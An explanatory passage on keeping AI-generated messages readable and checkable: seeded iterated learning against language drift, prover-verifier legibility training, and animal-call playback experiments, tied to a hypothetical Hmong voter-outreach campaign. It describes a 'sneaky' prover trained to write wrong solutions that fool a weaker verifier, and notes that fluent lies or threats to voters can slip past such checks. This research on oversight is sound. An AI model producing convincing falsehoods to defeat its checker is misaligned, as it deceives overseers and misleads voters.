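Changing the training may keep messages readable in the first place. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the game of translating French into German by way of English. Their method repeats a short cycle:

1. Copy the speaker and listener, and train the copies on the reward for a short time.
2. Have the copied speaker write English messages for many French captions.
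3. Train the original speaker to imitate those messages, but only for a limited number of steps.
4. Let the original listener adjust to its speaker, then start again.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Regular patterns are easier than odd ones to learn from limited examples, so the speaker should pick up the improvements without much of the strange wording. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the speaker's English after imitation than to the English it had imitated.

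The table shows how much the translations improved or worsened, in points on the BLEU scale described earlier.

| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Only the listener learns | +5.3 | No change |
| Both learn from the reward | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | About the same |

Mixing human translations into the training with enough weight also stopped the drift, but the German scores were then 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

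The method has to run throughout training. When the researchers stopped it and continued training with the reward alone, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. Rare words caused trouble even with the method in place. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues report that the method made the speaker worse at predicting human text, and propose combining it with training on human examples. Noukhovitch and colleagues failed to reproduce the original results, which is another reason for caution.

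The Hmong campaign could use the method without reading Hmong or collecting more examples of it, whereas grounding messages in captioned pictures requires new data. But the speaker must write good Hmong at the start, because the method is meant to preserve the language the speaker already has.

It also does nothing to prevent fluent lies. If the copied speaker writes about an invented fine in ordinary Hmong, the original will learn to do the same. A stock lie that fits every voter may be easier to imitate than true reminders whose details vary by precinct.

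### Rewarding messages that a weaker reader can check

*Legibility training* rewards a model for writing answers that a weaker model can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested it at OpenAI on grade-school math problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became hard to understand. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

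The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. They prompted the prover to be either "helpful" and give a correct solution, or "sneaky" and give a wrong one that the verifier would rate as correct. In each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then trained the prover to write solutions the verifier would accept.

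Suppose the verifier scores a solution 0.8 above the average for that problem. A helpful prover earns +0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. For a sneaky prover, the signs are reversed. Either prover gets −1 for a solution that scores below average. The helpful prover is therefore rewarded only for solutions that are correct and convincing, and the verifier learns from the sneaky prover's most convincing wrong solutions.

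By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and more of the solutions were correct. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover's accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

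The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, measured by computing power used in training. The researchers suspect that such a small verifier can't check the work at all. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, which the researchers suspect is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

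One of their other experiments is closer to the campaign's situation. They rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct, though they still used the right answers to retrain the verifier after each round. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool. A pilot study with people found no significant improvement in their ability to judge the solutions, although the researchers say the pilot had design flaws.

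Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver's solutions were right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten ones 56.9%. Their own version of Kirchner and colleagues' method was right only 22.3% of the time. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, though they thought the solutions became shorter and better organized.

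The rewriting model has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. It may also give a clear argument that the solver never used. Such an argument is acceptable if the reader only wants to check the answer, but it wouldn't show why the solver chose it.

Both versions need problems with known answers. The campaign knows the registration deadline and the polling hours, so it could train a verifier to recognize false statements about them in Hmong. It would have much more trouble deciding whether a message about a candidate's record is fair. Legibility training also doesn't discourage coercion, because a threat like "We'll tell your neighbors if you stay home" can be clear and true.

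### Playing calls to animals

Biologists who study animal calls have no one to translate them. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) describes Mr Waffles, a Yorkshire terrier with more than a million TikTok followers, who presses buttons that play recorded words. When his owner disagrees that he's hungry, he presses one that plays a swear word. People laugh whether or not he knows what the word means, so he only has to learn which button gets a reaction, like a speaker trained on an outcome-only reward.

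In a *playback experiment*, researchers play a call through a loudspeaker and watch how animals respond. Around 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarm calls to wild vervet monkeys in Kenya. Monkeys on the ground tended to run into trees when they heard a leopard alarm, look up after an eagle alarm and look down after a snake alarm. No predator was there, so the calls alone were enough to cause these responses.

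This is good evidence of positive listening, but it doesn't show what the message means. The leopard alarm might mean "leopard" or "climb a tree". As with the hexagon and the lever, two messages with different meanings can produce the same action.

Cheney and Seyfarth later found a way to compare meanings more directly. They repeatedly played one monkey's call about a rival group when no rivals were near, until the other monkeys mostly stopped responding. The listeners then also paid less attention to the same monkey's other call about rival groups, even though it sounded different. But when they had learned to ignore a monkey's false leopard alarms, they still responded to its eagle alarms. The monkeys were responding to what the calls were about, not just how they sounded, and the researchers could see this without translating the calls.

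Synthetic calls let researchers change one feature at a time. In 2006, Vincent Janik and colleagues synthesized versions of the signature whistles that identify individual bottlenose dolphins, keeping the rise and fall in pitch but removing other features of the animal's voice. Dolphins still tended to respond more to the whistles of relatives than to those of other dolphins, so the pitch pattern carried information about identity. This kind of test changes a message's form to find out which parts matter to the listener, unlike a paraphrase test, which changes the form but keeps the meaning.

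Generative models can suggest which features of a message to test. Sperm whales communicate in short patterns of clicks called codas. *Listening to the Deep* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which Beguš, Leban and Gero trained a model to produce realistic codas. They then set the model's internal variables to extreme values to see which features of the sound those variables controlled. The results are hypotheses about what whales might encode. The study examined the model, not the whales' responses, and nobody yet knows what the codas mean.

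Even a playback with real animals can mislead. Animals that don't respond may have understood the call but had no reason to act, and those that do may be reacting to an unnatural sound in a synthetic call. Repeating one recording tests only that recording, so researchers need several examples of each type of call, along with control sounds. These problems are worse in the field, where background noise and equipment vary. Stowell (2026), in *Twelve quick tips for applying deep learning to animal sounds*, advises researchers to allow for such variation and to evaluate their models by the practical consequences of errors.

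An error can also harm the animals. A synthetic call might be a false alarm or a threat from a rival. Cheney and Seyfarth's monkeys learned to ignore a caller whose alarms proved false, which could put them in danger if its next alarm were real. Training a model to produce the strongest reaction would increase the risk, since an alarm may get a stronger reaction than a greeting.

Existing limits on playing sounds to animals mostly concern disturbance, because regulators can't judge what a call means. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act covers actions that could disrupt behavior such as nursing, breeding or feeding, so researchers generally need a permit to play sounds to wild whales. Under the American Birding Association's code of ethics, birders should limit their use of recordings, particularly around threatened species.

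Cautious researchers would begin with recorded calls whose usual context they know, and play each one only a few times. They would avoid mothers with young, leave some groups undisturbed for comparison, and stop if the animals stopped feeding or fled. Researchers can follow these rules without understanding the calls, but the rules protect animals only from harm that someone can observe. If a whale left the area and changed its behavior a week later, the researchers might never find out.
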